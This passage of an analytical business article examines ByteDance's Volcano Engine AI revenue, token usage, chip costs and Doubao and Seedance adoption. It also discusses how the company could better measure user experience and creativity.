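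Management's evidence on customers is good but weaker than it sounds. More than 200 companies have each used over a trillion tokens, twice as many as at the end of 2025, and Tan says almost none of the first 100 have left. But at 1.96 yuan per million, a trillion tokens costs just under 2 million yuan (about $290,000), so a customer could pass the threshold for little more than the cost of a few engineers. The low departure rate also covers a short period, and Tan accepts that customers can easily switch models until they build them into their core systems.

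Sales have grown faster than Volcano Engine planned. CnTechPost reported in March that Volcano Engine had raised its 2026 target from 10 billion yuan. In an interview translated by KrASIA, 36Kr said it had heard of a new target of 15 billion for MaaS. At July's rate of about 2.2 billion yuan a month, the last five months of the year would bring in 11 billion, which is most of the new target if both figures cover the same sales.

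Covering the cost of the chips is a much larger test. If ByteDance spends 200 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026 and the equipment lasts five years, depreciation will be 40 billion yuan a year. At July's rate, AI sales are about 27 billion yuan a year, and they also have to cover electricity, researchers and earlier purchases. Douyin uses some of the chips, so AI sales needn't cover the whole amount. Tan says the MaaS market is growing five- to tenfold a year, and at close to that pace ByteDance's sales would pass 40 billion yuan within months. But if most of the growth is in cheap reused tokens, revenue will grow much more slowly than use.

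Management's case is therefore stronger for businesses than for consumers. Companies are already paying large sums for Seedance, while the case for Doubao depends on subscriptions that began in June and on an office product that had no announced price at its launch. ByteDance also raised the price of its internal "Doubao shares" by 30.8%, from $10 to $13.08, but the company sets that price itself, so the increase reflects only management's expectations.

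### Creativity and experience

Income is a rough measure of whether ByteDance has improved anyone's experience, and token use is a worse one, because a model that needs five attempts to fix a program uses more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. User numbers reflect whether people find an assistant worth opening, but also how strongly Douyin promotes it.

ByteDance has published a few measures besides volume. Tan says Seedance's weekday load is more than twice its weekend load and takes this as a sign of professional use. 张 reports that in a trial with outside developers, more than 60% thought Doubao 2.1 Pro produced better results than Claude Opus 4.6 on real coding tasks. The trial comes closer to measuring users' experience, though ByteDance ran it and chose the rival model.

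Creativity is harder to measure. The Next Web writes that Seedance has cut the production time of some short dramas from months to weeks, and that the research firm DataEye expects China's market for AI-made short dramas to reach 40 billion yuan in 2026. This shows that people can make more films for less money. A director who can now afford to film an unusual script gains creatively, but the market total also includes films from studios that copy recent hits.

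ByteDance knows how to run a better test because it already does so for Douyin. It could give a random half of Doubao's users a newer model for several months and compare how often each group completes its tasks, has to correct the answer, or renews a subscription. For Seedance, it could ask film-makers to judge finished work without telling them which model made it. The company has apparently published no such experiments for Doubao.
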